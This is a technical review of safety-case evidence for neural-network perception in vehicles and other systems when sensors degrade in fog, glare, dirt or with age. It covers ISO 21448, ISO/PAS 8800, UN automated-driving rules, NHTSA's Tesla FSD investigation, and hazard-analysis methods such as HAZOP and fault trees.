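# Safety case evidence for learned components under sensor degradation

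## Safety cases, learned components and degraded sensors

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Developers prepare one before a system enters service, and assessors or regulators decide whether it convinces them. Making a convincing case is harder when the system contains a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. It is harder still under sensor degradation, which is any loss of quality in sensor data, whether from weather, light, dirt, ageing, misalignment or electronic noise.

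Most published work on the problem concerns road vehicles. Trains, aircraft and robots carry similar cameras and neural networks, but they differ from cars in stopping distance and in the chance that a human can take over, so results from cars may not hold for them.

Even a simple system raises most of the difficulties. Suppose a car has one camera behind the windscreen. A neural network searches each image for pedestrians, and the car brakes hard when the network finds one in the car's path. The manufacturer wants to sell this car to people who drive in fog.

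### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is an assertion about the system, such as "the car brakes in time for pedestrians in fog". Evidence is the factual material used to support the claim, and the argument is the reasoning for why that material supports it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use this division in the argument templates for autonomous systems that they wrote for Dstl, the British defence laboratory. For the fog claim, the evidence might include track trials and a perturbation test, which degrades an input by a controlled amount and compares the resulting output with the output on the clean input.

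The claim as it stands is too loose to test. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, makes the point with a nearly identical example. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves open what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance and behind how much cover the network must find one, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate. He writes the refined requirement as a contract:

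for every input i, A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here A(i) means that the input meets the stated assumptions, M(i) is the system's output, and G is what the developer guarantees about that output. The assumptions rest largely on the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the developers designed the system to operate. In the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), these include environmental conditions, the vehicle's speed and the capabilities of its sensors. Suppose the ODD covers speeds up to 50 km/h and fog with at least 50 metres of visibility. The guarantee then does not cover thicker fog, so the case needs a further claim that the car recognises such fog and responds sensibly.

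Nobody can check the contract for every possible image, and a learned component has a set of training images instead of the full specification a conventional program would have. The evidence can therefore only make the claim probable, and someone has to decide in advance how probable is enough. They do this by setting an acceptance criterion, the level of risk or performance that the evidence must meet, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour. The safety case must then show that the residual risk, which is the risk remaining after all safety measures, satisfies this criterion.

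Real safety cases run to hundreds of claims, and engineers often draw them as diagrams. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, has six main elements. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines them as follows. The last column applies them to the car.

| Element | Shape | Content | In the fog case |
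|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The car brakes in time for pedestrians in fog |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How lower goals support a higher one | Argue over detection and braking separately |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Report of track trials in artificial fog |
| Context | Rounded box | Information that fixes the scope | Visibility of 50 m or more, speed up to 50 km/h |
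| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement left without support | The wipers keep the windscreen clear |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for a claim or strategy | Why 50 m is a sensible limit |

Arrows with solid heads run from a goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to its context, assumptions and justifications. Loops are not allowed, so no goal can support itself. A hollow diamond under a goal marks a line of argument that the developer has not worked out. An assumption, drawn as an oval, applies to the whole argument beneath the element it is attached to. This matters for degraded sensors because, if the wipers do not keep the windscreen clear as assumed, every goal in that argument loses its support, however good the trials were.

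SCSC states that the notation documents an argument but does not establish its truth. Bloomfield and colleagues, who use a different notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, add "defeaters", which are explicit reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, such as a trial in which the car hit the dummy. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for the claim. For example, the artificial fog on the test track may have had larger droplets than natural fog, which would make the good results there weaker evidence than they appear.

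### One image in fog

A pedestrian stands 40 metres ahead of a car in fog. Water droplets scatter some of the light from her coat away from the camera and scatter daylight towards it, which adds haze to the image. Contrast falls roughly as e^(−βd), where d is the distance and β is the density of the fog. By the usual convention, visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, so a visibility of 50 metres gives a β of about 0.06 per metre. At that density, the pedestrian has about 9% of the contrast she would have in clear air.

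The network detects nobody in this pale image. It sends a list of detected objects to the planner, the software that decides how the car should move. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) sorts the errors in such lists by whether the system gets an object's state (such as its speed), class or existence wrong. A pedestrian missing from the list is an error of existence, a false negative. The planner's only information about the street is this list. The correct action for an empty list is to drive on, so the car does not brake.

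Missing the pedestrian in one image does no harm. In an illustrative case, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 23 metres to stop, given half a second of delay and a wet road that allows a deceleration of 6 m/s². Between 40 and 23 metres from the pedestrian it has 1.2 seconds, or about 24 images at 20 per second. The network could miss her in 20 of them and the car could still stop in time. But consecutive images show much the same fog, and even at 23 metres only a quarter of the contrast has returned. Misses in fog therefore tend to come in long runs, which is why Burton lists a maximum number of successive errors as a possible requirement alongside an average error rate.

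Burton's own account of such failures works backwards from the unsafe action. The car failed to brake because nothing downstream corrected the network's wrong output. The output was wrong because fog exposed a weakness in the network. That weakness came from training, perhaps because the training set contained few foggy images. A developer can break this chain in several places, for example by adding foggy training data or checking the network's outputs.

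### Failure without an error signal

Simple diagnostic software can detect a cut camera cable because no images arrive. In fog, the network still receives an image of the right size at the right time, processes it as usual, and returns an empty list of objects. The software does not detect this failure because an empty list is a valid output and, on most stretches of road, the correct one.

The network's confidence score has two weaknesses as a remedy in fog. Burton gives the standard meaning of the score, which is that about 80% of the objects a model detects with a score of 0.8 should be real. First, the score belongs to a detected object, so a missed pedestrian has none. Some networks also score background regions, but these commonly use a formula that makes the scores for all known classes add up to one. A grey smear unlike anything in training is still scored against those classes, and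 "background" may get nearly all of the total. Second, a score can be right on average and wrong in fog. Suppose a network makes 10,000 detections at 0.8 in clear air, of which 8,100 are correct, and 200 in fog, of which 80 are correct. Then 80.2% of all the detections are correct, but only 40% of those in fog are.

Developers therefore add a runtime monitor, which checks inputs or outputs during operation and raises an alarm when they appear unsafe. The alarm triggers a fallback, a safer behaviour such as slowing, stopping or handing over control. But a monitor that checks the same foggy image as the detector may fail at the same time as the detector. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate safeguards fail from one cause.

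A US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras, concerns a monitor of this kind. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened it in October 2024 after a Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian, as CarComplaints.com recounts in *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the problem as a failure of the car's "degradation detection system" to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. In March 2026 the agency moved to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall. According to a Reuters report in Malay Mail, *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026), NHTSA had reports of nine incidents that may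 be tied to the issue, one of them fatal. In many of the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

These are concerns under investigation, not findings. According to NHTSA, Tesla's own analysis was that a newer version of the detection system might have affected three of the incidents. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asks about timing as well as detection, since a driver cannot act on an alert that comes just before impact.

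### Kinds of degradation

Fog, a film of condensation and an old lens coating can all produce a similar pale image, and the network may fail in the same way on all three. The causes are still worth separating because they last for different lengths of time and call for different responses.

Weather and light conditions that degrade sensors include rain, snow, fog, darkness and low sun. They come and go within seconds or hours and tend to affect every camera facing the same way. Glare is particularly bad because it drives pixels to their maximum value, and later processing cannot recover what those pixels would have shown.

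Contamination is matter such as mud, salt, insects or ice on the lens or windscreen. It stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves behind it, which a monitor can check for. It remains until someone or something removes it.

Sensors age and become misaligned over months or years as coatings haze, pixels fail and mounts work loose. A misaligned camera can produce a flawless image and still give the wrong positions for objects. If it points one degree to the side, a pedestrian 40 metres away appears about 70 centimetres from her true position, which may be enough to confuse whether she is on the kerb or in the lane.

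Electronic noise is random variation in pixel values. It is worst in heat and at night, when the camera amplifies a weak signal. ISO notes that a sensor's mounting can also matter, because vibration makes the sensor's output noisy.

Lost or late frames affect the timing of the images but not their content. At 50 km/h, the car covers 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. If the image freezes on an empty road, the network may continue to classify the road as empty, which is correct for that frame but may no longer be true.

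These causes also combine. A salt film on a windscreen that is harmless by day can make oncoming headlights white out the image at night. Testing each cause alone would miss this.

### Faults and functional insufficiencies

A fault is something broken or wrongly made, such as a cut cable, a dead pixel row or a bug in the software that runs the network. A car can fail to detect a pedestrian in fog without any fault. The cause is then what ISO calls a functional insufficiency, a weakness in a system's specification or performance that can lead to a hazard. The fog is the triggering condition, the combination of scenario conditions that activates the insufficiency and so contributes to hazardous behaviour. In the road-vehicle industry, ISO 26262 covers faults and ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies.

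A dirty camera lens is hard to classify as a fault or an insufficiency because the same smear can have different causes. The camera works as built and the dirt comes from outside, so the dirt looks like a triggering condition, as fog would be. But if the lens is dirty because the washer pump has failed, there is a fault. If the pump works but the designers made it too weak for winter roads, there is again an insufficiency.

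As a sensor slowly ages, its degradation can go from being within specification to counting as a fault. Suppose the maker's specification allows a camera to lose 20% of its sensitivity. At a 19% loss, the camera still meets its specification, but a network trained on images from new cameras may already be missing people at dusk. At a 21% loss, the same ageing counts as a fault, even though conditions in the street have not changed.

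ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, and its standard separates the two mainly by the measures each requires. The standard's overview of hazard causes places the effects of a vehicle's surroundings, including weather, under both standards.

The classification matters because the two analyses examine different things and lead to different remedies. A fault analysis estimates how often a part fails and checks whether a self-test catches the failure, which leads to better parts, spares and diagnostics. An analysis of insufficiencies identifies the conditions that expose a weakness and estimates how common they are in the ODD. It leads to more training data, another type of sensor or a narrower ODD. If only the fault analysis covers the ageing camera, nobody tests how the network performs during the years when the camera is gradually declining but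 still within specification. Nobody may have estimated how often cameras fail outright if the case appears only in the analysis of insufficiencies. It seems safest to enter such cases in both.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a hands-off driving feature whose perception software decides whether the road is suitable. The fault analysis gave it the lowest rating, which carries no special safety requirements, because the driver stays responsible throughout. A parallel analysis of insufficiencies found that the software could wrongly judge a road suitable and invite the driver to let go of the wheel, which could lead to severe injuries. The example is a paper exercise that assumes the residual risk is too high instead of measuring it, but it does show that a low rating in the fault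 analysis cannot replace the analysis of insufficiencies.

### Raw sensor data and generated text

The learned components discussed so far read raw sensor data, the pixel values from the camera. Some newer designs also feed text to components further downstream. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and text and produces actions, often with a written explanation. Generated text is text that a model writes about a scene or a decision, and a text-consuming component is a planner, monitor or other part that bases its output wholly or partly on such text. The quality that matters in the text is its grounding, the agreement between what it says and what is in the scene. Fog lowers the contrast of a camera image, and a monitor can measure that loss. But if a model turns the foggy image into the sentence "The road ahead is clear", nothing in the wording or grammar shows that the image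 was degraded, and a component that reads only the sentence has no pixels to inspect.

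## What standards and regulators require to be shown

The manufacturer of the fog-braking car would start with ISO 21448 because the camera misses the pedestrian even though it works as built. The standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), applies to emergency intervention systems and to driving automation from level 1, where the car assists with steering or speed, to level 5, where it drives itself anywhere. Its example causes of hazardous behaviour include a lack of robustness to "sensor input variations" and "diverse environmental conditions". ISO considers these causes particularly relevant to machine learning.

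ISO describes the document as "a general argument framework and guidance". It sets out the order in which engineers should work and the results they should record at each step. The manufacturer still has to choose and defend the figures, such as how many missed pedestrians are tolerable or how thick the test fog should be.

### The order of work in ISO 21448

Engineers first specify the function and its design (clause 5), including known performance insufficiencies and their countermeasures. For the fog case, they would specify a detection distance greater than the 23 metres the car needs to stop from 50 km/h, and the lowest visibility at which the network must achieve it. The specification must also cover parts outside the software. ISO notes that the windscreen's optical properties can affect the safety of a camera behind it.

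Clause 6 then covers the hazards, their risk and the acceptance criteria for the residual risk. A hazard here is something the whole car does, so low contrast is not one. Failing to brake for a pedestrian is a hazard, and so is braking hard for a grey smear in fog when another driver is following closely. The criteria need to limit both, because a car that braked for every smear would pass if they limited only missed pedestrians.

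Engineers then look for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions (clause 7). ISO divides this search into planning algorithms (7.3.2), sensors and actuators (7.3.3) and reasonably foreseeable misuse (7.3.4), and degraded input is relevant to all three. In fog, for example, the camera loses contrast, the planner treats an empty object list as an empty road, and the driver may go faster than they did before they had a car that brakes for pedestrians in fog.

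For each triggering condition, they estimate whether the system's response is acceptable (7.4). They judge the whole system, so missed detections in a few images are acceptable if the car still stops in time. Suppose visibility falls from 50 metres to 30. The pedestrian at the 23-metre stopping distance then has about 10% of her clear-air contrast instead of 25%. If the network rarely detects anyone at that contrast, the response is unacceptable and the design has to change.

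ISO groups the possible changes (clause 8) into system modifications, functional restrictions, handing over authority and measures against misuse. Adding a radar would be a system modification. Under a functional restriction, the manufacturer could promise automatic braking only up to about 37 km/h when visibility is 30 metres. From that speed the car needs roughly 14 metres to stop, the distance at which the pedestrian again has a quarter of her contrast. Each change needs its own evidence, because the restriction works only if the car can measure visibility, and a handover works only if the driver has time to react. The engineers therefore update the specification with each change (8.4) and repeat the analysis.

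### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 (4.2.2) sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The entries below apply these areas to the fog-braking car.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Thin fog in which the network detects pedestrians early | Fog with 30 m visibility, in which the network misses them |
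| **Unknown** | Combinations nobody has considered but the car handles | A salt film, wet asphalt and oncoming headlights together, which nobody has tried |

Developers have to reduce both known and unknown hazards. Analysis and driving turn unknown hazards into known ones, and design changes or a narrower ODD make known hazards harmless or keep the car away from them. Sensor degradation makes it harder to find all the unknown hazards because it can alter any scene. Even if developers have tested a crossing a hundred times with a clean lens, a dirty lens makes it a new case for the network.

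The verification and validation strategy (clause 9) therefore has to serve two purposes. For known scenarios (clause 10), engineers check sensing, planning and actuation separately, then test the integrated system and evaluate the remaining risk. In fog, the separate checks would show how often the network detects a pedestrian at each distance and whether the planner can handle gaps in the object list, and the integrated test would show whether the car stops. ISO's examples of suitable methods include injecting potential triggering conditions, connecting the real software or hardware to a simulation (in-the-loop testing), and running trials on test tracks.

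Engineers cannot list unknown scenarios (clause 11), so they can only estimate the remaining risk, for instance from long-term driving. The estimate depends on where and when they drive, so a million kilometres in a dry summer would provide almost no evidence about salt films.

Engineers then weigh all of this and recommend whether to release the function (clause 12). After release, they observe it in the field and resolve the problems they find (clause 13). ISO added clause 13 in 2022, and the 2019 version had no equivalent. Field observation matters a good deal for degraded sensors because a test fleet consists mostly of new cars with clean, well-aligned cameras, while ten-year-old lens coatings are found only in the field.

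### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for learned components

ISO 21448 addresses functional insufficiencies in general. In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, usually cited as ISO/PAS 8800, which extends both ISO 21448 and the fault standard ISO 26262 to AI. ISO acknowledges that applications vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for it to set detailed requirements that would guarantee a low enough risk. The document mainly helps each project build its own assurance argument, the part of the safety case that concerns the AI.

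Clause 8.5.2 covers the categories of evidence for that argument, and later clauses describe the sources of that evidence, which are the component's design, data, tests, safety analysis and operating record. They cover data at particular length, from the safety analysis of a dataset to its verification and maintenance. A dataset needs its own verification because tests of the network can miss labelling errors. In fog, for example, the people who label the images may not see a pedestrian and may mark the road as empty. The network then learns to ignore faint figures, and a test on images with the same labelling errors counts each miss as a correct answer.

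The next clause (8.6) concerns quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. A target for the example might be that the network detects 99% of pedestrians between 23 and 40 metres away in fog with at least 50 metres of visibility. A test can show that it did so on 5,000 images, but not that those images resemble the fog in which customers will drive, that the labels are right, or that 99% is enough to keep the car within its acceptance criterion. Those points need qualitative arguments, which an assessor can reject even if they accept the test result.

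Refining the input space (9.5.3) is the most useful of these steps for sensor degradation. An ODD describes the world in terms such as "fog" and "up to 50 km/h", but the network receives pixels, which can differ greatly within one such term. A pedestrian 40 metres away keeps about 55% of their contrast at 200 metres' visibility, 30% at 100 metres and 9% at 50 metres. A single detection rate for "fog" would average over all of these conditions, so a test set with plenty of thin fog would produce a good average even if detection were poor at 50 metres' visibility. A refined definition would split the input by visibility, distance, light and the state of the lens, so engineers can set requirements and report results for each part. They still have to decide how finely to split it, because each extra division leaves fewer test images per part.

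ISO/PAS 8800 also applies where a manufacturer uses AI as a safety mechanism. A learned runtime monitor that looks for fog or dirt therefore needs its own requirements, data and tests, much like the pedestrian detector it protects. The standard also covers the period after release, including periodic re-evaluation during operation (14.5) and retraining, re-validation and re-approval (14.8.3). Retraining with added foggy images produces a new network, and some of the evidence for the old one may no longer apply.

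### UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083

UL 4600, which the American standards body UL first published in 2020, covers the safety case for a whole autonomous product. Developers must present claims, argument and evidence, and have an independent assessor review them. They work through long lists of topics, with separate groups on the ODD, sensing, perception and machine learning, and either address each applicable topic or explain why they have not. The standard sets no minimum for performance in fog. For degraded sensing, the lists mostly help by making it harder to overlook something, such as a sensor that slowly drifts out of alignment. Developers also define safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim in the safety case still holds once vehicles are on the road. For the wiper assumption in the fog case, an indicator could be how often the camera reports an obscured windscreen while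 the wipers are running.

ISO/TS 5083:2025 covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems, which drive the car rather than assist a driver. It links the vehicle-level work to the AI work. ISO describes its Annex B as an application of ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving, and lists it as one of the places where hazard and risk analysis for the vehicle can be done. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 would be more relevant than ISO/TS 5083 to the fog-braking car, because its driver remains in charge.

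### Who breaks down the risk?

ISO excludes hazard and risk analysis from ISO/PAS 8800 and leaves it to the vehicle level. An engineer responsible for the pedestrian detector could object that this assumes the hardest step is already complete. The acceptance criterion concerns collisions per hour of driving, but the detector needs a requirement about misses per image, or consecutive misses, at a given distance and fog density. Somebody has to derive that requirement from the criterion, and the result depends on how often drivers meet fog, how the planner handles gaps in detection and how strongly consecutive misses are correlated. If the derivation is wrong, the car can be unsafe even when the detector meets every requirement.

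It is reasonable to argue that only the people who know the vehicle can set a component's target, because the component's risk depends on how it is used. The same detector could be harmless in a parking aid and deadly on a motorway. ISO/PAS 8800 contains a workflow for deriving requirements for the AI (9.4) and material on metrics and thresholds (9.5.5). The integrated tests in ISO 21448 also give engineers a chance to notice a bad conversion.

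The reply makes clear who is responsible, but not how to do the calculation. The integrated tests also offer little protection in fog unless they include enough of it, and a team that underestimated the fog when it set the requirement may well have underestimated it in the test plan too.

### The UN rules on automated driving

These four documents are voluntary, although a contract or a regulator can make them obligatory in practice. WP.29, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum, adopted rules in June 2026 that have more force. The forum voted on identical sets of rules under two international agreements, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald.

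Under the 1958 agreement, a car approved in one participating country can go on sale in the others without further checks. These countries' version of the automated driving regulation is UN Regulation No. 185. It covers passenger and goods vehicles and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations. The United States, Canada and China do not belong to that agreement and voted under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that their version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, takes effect only through each country's own rule-making. China has begun this process, and Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the industry ministry is preparing mandatory national standards with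 more detailed technical requirements.

Reports differ on when Regulation No. 185 will take effect. The secretary of the UN working party told AFP that he expected January 2027, while *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), from the Emirati news agency WAM, gave a timeframe of about a month. January is more plausible because countries normally have six months to object to a new regulation under the 1958 agreement.

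The rules make a safety case compulsory. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal and lists a documented safety case showing that the system can perform the entire driving task, a safety management system, validation by virtual, track and real-world testing, and monitoring after deployment. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules rely on these more than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. For degraded sensing, much therefore depends on the quality of the manufacturer's argument and the authority's ability to find flaws in it.

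The rules set performance requirements for nominal, critical and failure situations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A failed camera looks like a failure situation, but fog inside the ODD presumably isn't one, since nothing has failed. A manufacturer would therefore have to show good performance in fog as part of normal driving. WAM reports that automated driving must also match or exceed a competent human driver. Competent drivers slow down in fog, so a fair comparison would be with a driver who has slowed down. A manufacturer that compared its system with an average over all weather could hide poor performance in the few hours a year when visibility is low.

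Much may depend on a further document explaining the rules and the evidence they require. The working party expected a refined draft in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

The rules leave out assisted systems altogether. They would not apply to the fog-braking car or to Tesla's FSD.

### What NHTSA is asking Tesla

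American manufacturers certify their own cars, and the regulator, NHTSA, investigates when it suspects a defect. Its investigation of Tesla therefore began with crashes and is working back towards the safety evidence. In October 2024 NHTSA described the suspected problem as a failure of "system engineering controls" to react appropriately to reduced visibility. In March 2026 it more specifically named the degradation detection system. Between those dates the number of cars covered rose from about 2.4 million to 3.2 million. In addition to the nine crashes, NHTSA is analysing six incidents that may be related.

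Tesla first deployed that detection system in mid-2021, when it started to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It began work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted a report on a fatal crash. In April 2025 it announced another remedy, "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. NHTSA noted the statement and in July 2026 asked Tesla for the tests behind it.

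NHTSA's July letter to Tesla is the most detailed public list of what a regulator wants to know about a driving system in poor visibility. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and names fog, glare and airborne dust as the concern. General rain and darkness may fall outside this definition because wipers and headlights can deal with them. Tesla must state which of the reduced-visibility conditions the system recognises and drives through, which make it hand control to the driver, and which it cannot recognise. The request closely resembles step 7.4 of ISO 21448, so a manufacturer that had worked through the standard would already have documented much of the answer.

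For every condition that leads to a handover, NHTSA wants the time between:

- the obscurity coming into view and the system recognising it
- recognition and the decision to stay engaged or disengage
- the first detection and any alert to the driver
- the alert and disengagement

At 100 km/h a car covers 28 metres each second, so a driver who needs two seconds to take over travels 56 metres before doing anything.

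NHTSA also asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately it measures their relative speed. It asks for the known severity of each condition, such as the fog density, with each result. For two versions of Tesla's "vision failsafe", it asks for the sizes of the training, validation and test sets, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, and the counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms. It also asks for the alarm threshold and the reasons for any change to it.

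Tesla must also describe any trade-off in updates that reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility, since a change that prevents false alarms can also suppress correct ones. The letter also requires Tesla to explain why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Detecting fog promptly does little good if the driver overlooks the warning.

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply and could face civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day if it did not answer fully. In October, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (Digital Trends, 2026) described the investigation as still under way.

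In the earlier phase, Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that occurred with the system engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. If a manufacturer plans to rely on field monitoring but cannot reliably identify crashes in fog from its records, a low count of such crashes is weak evidence of safety.

### Rail and aviation

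Under EU Implementing Regulation 402/2013, anyone proposing a significant change to a railway must assess its risks and have an independent body check the assessment. For signalling equipment, engineers normally write the safety case to the European standard EN 50129, which includes a part on operation under external influences. Long braking distances limit what a forward camera could contribute to such a case. A train braking at 0.7 m/s² from 160 km/h needs about 1.4 kilometres to stop, so in fog with 50 metres of visibility even a perfect detector would spot a pedestrian far too late for the train to stop. Main-line trains depend on signalling to keep the track ahead clear of other trains. A safety case that relies on a camera in fog is more plausible for trains moving at walking pace in a depot.

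Aviation regulators, unlike road regulators, set a numerical safety standard. Manufacturers of large aeroplanes must show that no single failure can cause a catastrophic failure condition and that such a condition is extremely improbable, which official guidance puts at about one in a billion flight hours. In a 2024 concept paper, which is guidance and not law, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked applicants to define an operational design domain for the learned component itself and to monitor whether its inputs stay inside that domain. EASA followed the paper with a regulatory proposal in November 2025. Such monitoring is easier to act on in an aircraft than in a car. A crew that loses a camera-based landing aid in fog can usually break off the approach and climb away on instruments, whereas a car has to respond sensibly while still on the road.

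## Finding the conditions that cause a learned component to fail

Clause 7 of ISO 21448 calls for a list of triggering conditions and the weaknesses they activate. For the fog-braking car, engineers can write much of this list at a desk. They then use models of the car and recordings from the road to find conditions that nobody had thought of.

### Guide words and noise factors

Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) came from the process industries in the 1970s. A team divides a system into parts, names the attributes of each part and pairs each attribute with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "part of". *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) explains that each pair describes a deviation from what the designers intended. The team then discusses the possible causes and consequences of each deviation.

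*CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) adapts the method to computer vision. It follows the information in an image through five "locations": light sources, medium, objects, observer and algorithm. The resulting checklist has more than 900 entries. One pairs the position of a light source with the guide word "part of", meaning that the camera sees only part of a lamp, which can overexpose some of the image. Zendel and colleagues tested six stereo-matching algorithms, which estimate distance from pairs of images, and found that the listed hazards clearly reduced their performance.

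For the fog-braking car, the method might produce rows like these:

| Location | Parameter and guide word | Deviation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | Height, less | Low sun ahead | Glare around the pedestrian |
| Medium | Transparency, less | Fog | Contrast falls with distance |
| Object | Reflectance, less | Dark coat | Little contrast to begin with |
| Observer | Clear lens area, part of | Salt film on half the lens | Haze on one side of the image |
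| Algorithm | Processing time, more | Overheated processor | The object list is out of date |

The result depends heavily on who is on the team. According to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), there is no systematic way to adapt the guide words to a new field, and the number of deviations grows rapidly if the team goes into too much detail. The rows above also treat each deviation separately, so no row combines fog with the dark coat.

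Another approach starts from a list of noise factors, which are anything that makes a sensor's output differ from what it should be. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to turn such a list into requirements. It starts with thirty camera noise factors that Li and colleagues compiled, in five groups: manufacturing differences, change over time, usage, environment and interaction with the rest of the vehicle.

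Experts first remove the factors that change neither the brightness nor the position of pixels. They then give each remaining factor a few states. For example, a lens scratch can be normal, low (tolerable for the network) or high (bad enough to impair detection). They also record which factors occur together. The example table has 22 factors.

The next step is to combine the states within each group into a grid of situations. The six factors in the usage group give 144 combinations, which the known dependencies reduce to 108. Each row sets the conditions under which a performance requirement applies. For instance, the detector must find pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away under the conditions in row 1, where nothing is degraded. Row 2 repeats the requirement with one factor changed. An assessor can therefore see which degraded conditions the requirement covers.

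This position paper uses illustrative expert input and reports no test of a network. Its example shows how much the result depends on the starting list of 22 factors, which omits fog and has only sensor saturation, extreme temperature and low light in its environment group. The method also removes factors that only change the frame rate or drop frames, so a frozen image of an empty road would need a separate analysis.

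### Fault trees that include insufficiencies

A fault tree shows how causes combine to produce a hazard. The hazard is at the top, connected through AND and OR gates to basic events below. In a conventional tree these events are faults, so the tree cannot include a condition such as fog, which doesn't break any part of the system.

Zeller's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* adds a second kind of basic event, the "deficiency", which combines an insufficiency with its triggering condition. Engineers draw a small tree for each component and connect the trees along the system's architecture. The analysis produces minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of faults and deficiencies that lead to the hazard. In the fog-braking car, "the network misses faint figures, in fog" would be a cut set on its own, which means the car has no safeguard to keep this weakness from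 causing a collision.

Zeller, who works at Siemens, tried the method on a small rover that detects pedestrians with a camera and measures distance with ultrasound. His slides also describe its use on the obstacle detector of a driverless regional train. The analysis is only qualitative so far because there is no accepted way to assign a probability to a deficiency. He notes that it is sometimes better to model the insufficiency and the triggering condition separately.

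Separate modelling helps when the same condition affects several components. Adee (2023) points out in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* that fault tree analysis assumes basic events are independent. Fog can violate that assumption badly. Suppose fog is present for 1% of driving time. In fog, the pedestrian detector and the fog monitor each fail half the time, and in clear air neither fails. Each then fails 0.5% of the time overall. A fault tree that treats the two failures as independent gives a joint failure rate of 0.5% × 0.5%, or 0.0025% of the time. Even if the two fail independently within fog, the real figure is 1% × 50% × 50%, or 0.25%, a hundred times higher.

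### Working back from a collision

Fault trees usually treat an event as something that happens or doesn't. This doesn't distinguish a single missed detection, which is harmless, from a long run of them, which can kill. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) uses patterns of errors over time as the events in the tree. STEAM models how such patterns lead to harm, and MoSAFE is the method for finding the patterns.

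In the main example, a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) approaches a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. It plans to brake gently, at 1 m/s², and stop 5 metres short. The analysts inject interruptions in the braking, in steps of a tenth of a second, and calculate the outcome. After each interruption the car has to brake harder, and it crashes if it would need more than its maximum of 8 m/s². Interruptions totalling less than 1.97 seconds cannot cause a collision in this model. If they total more than 3.57 seconds, the impact may fall into the most severe injury class.

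One long interruption is worse than several short ones of the same total length. A single 2.39-second interruption leads to the same 6 m/s impact as two interruptions totaling 4 seconds. The analysts therefore need to calculate only the worst case for each total length, not every possible sequence of interruptions.

The analysts then work backwards through the software. For each component, they look for the weakest precondition, which is the full set of input errors that would produce the dangerous output. The planner stops braking whenever the tracker loses the vehicle ahead. The tracker's exact precondition is hard to write down because it keeps tracking an object through a few missed frames, so they use a cautious approximation. Any 19 or more misses by the detector within 150 frames count as potentially dangerous, and fewer than 19 are safe.

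The calculation stops at the neural network because nobody can work out which images would produce those 19 misses. Engineers instead sort test recordings by conditions such as fog, road layout and the other vehicle's appearance, and measure how often the dangerous pattern occurs in each group. They can then compare these rates with an error limit derived from the same model.

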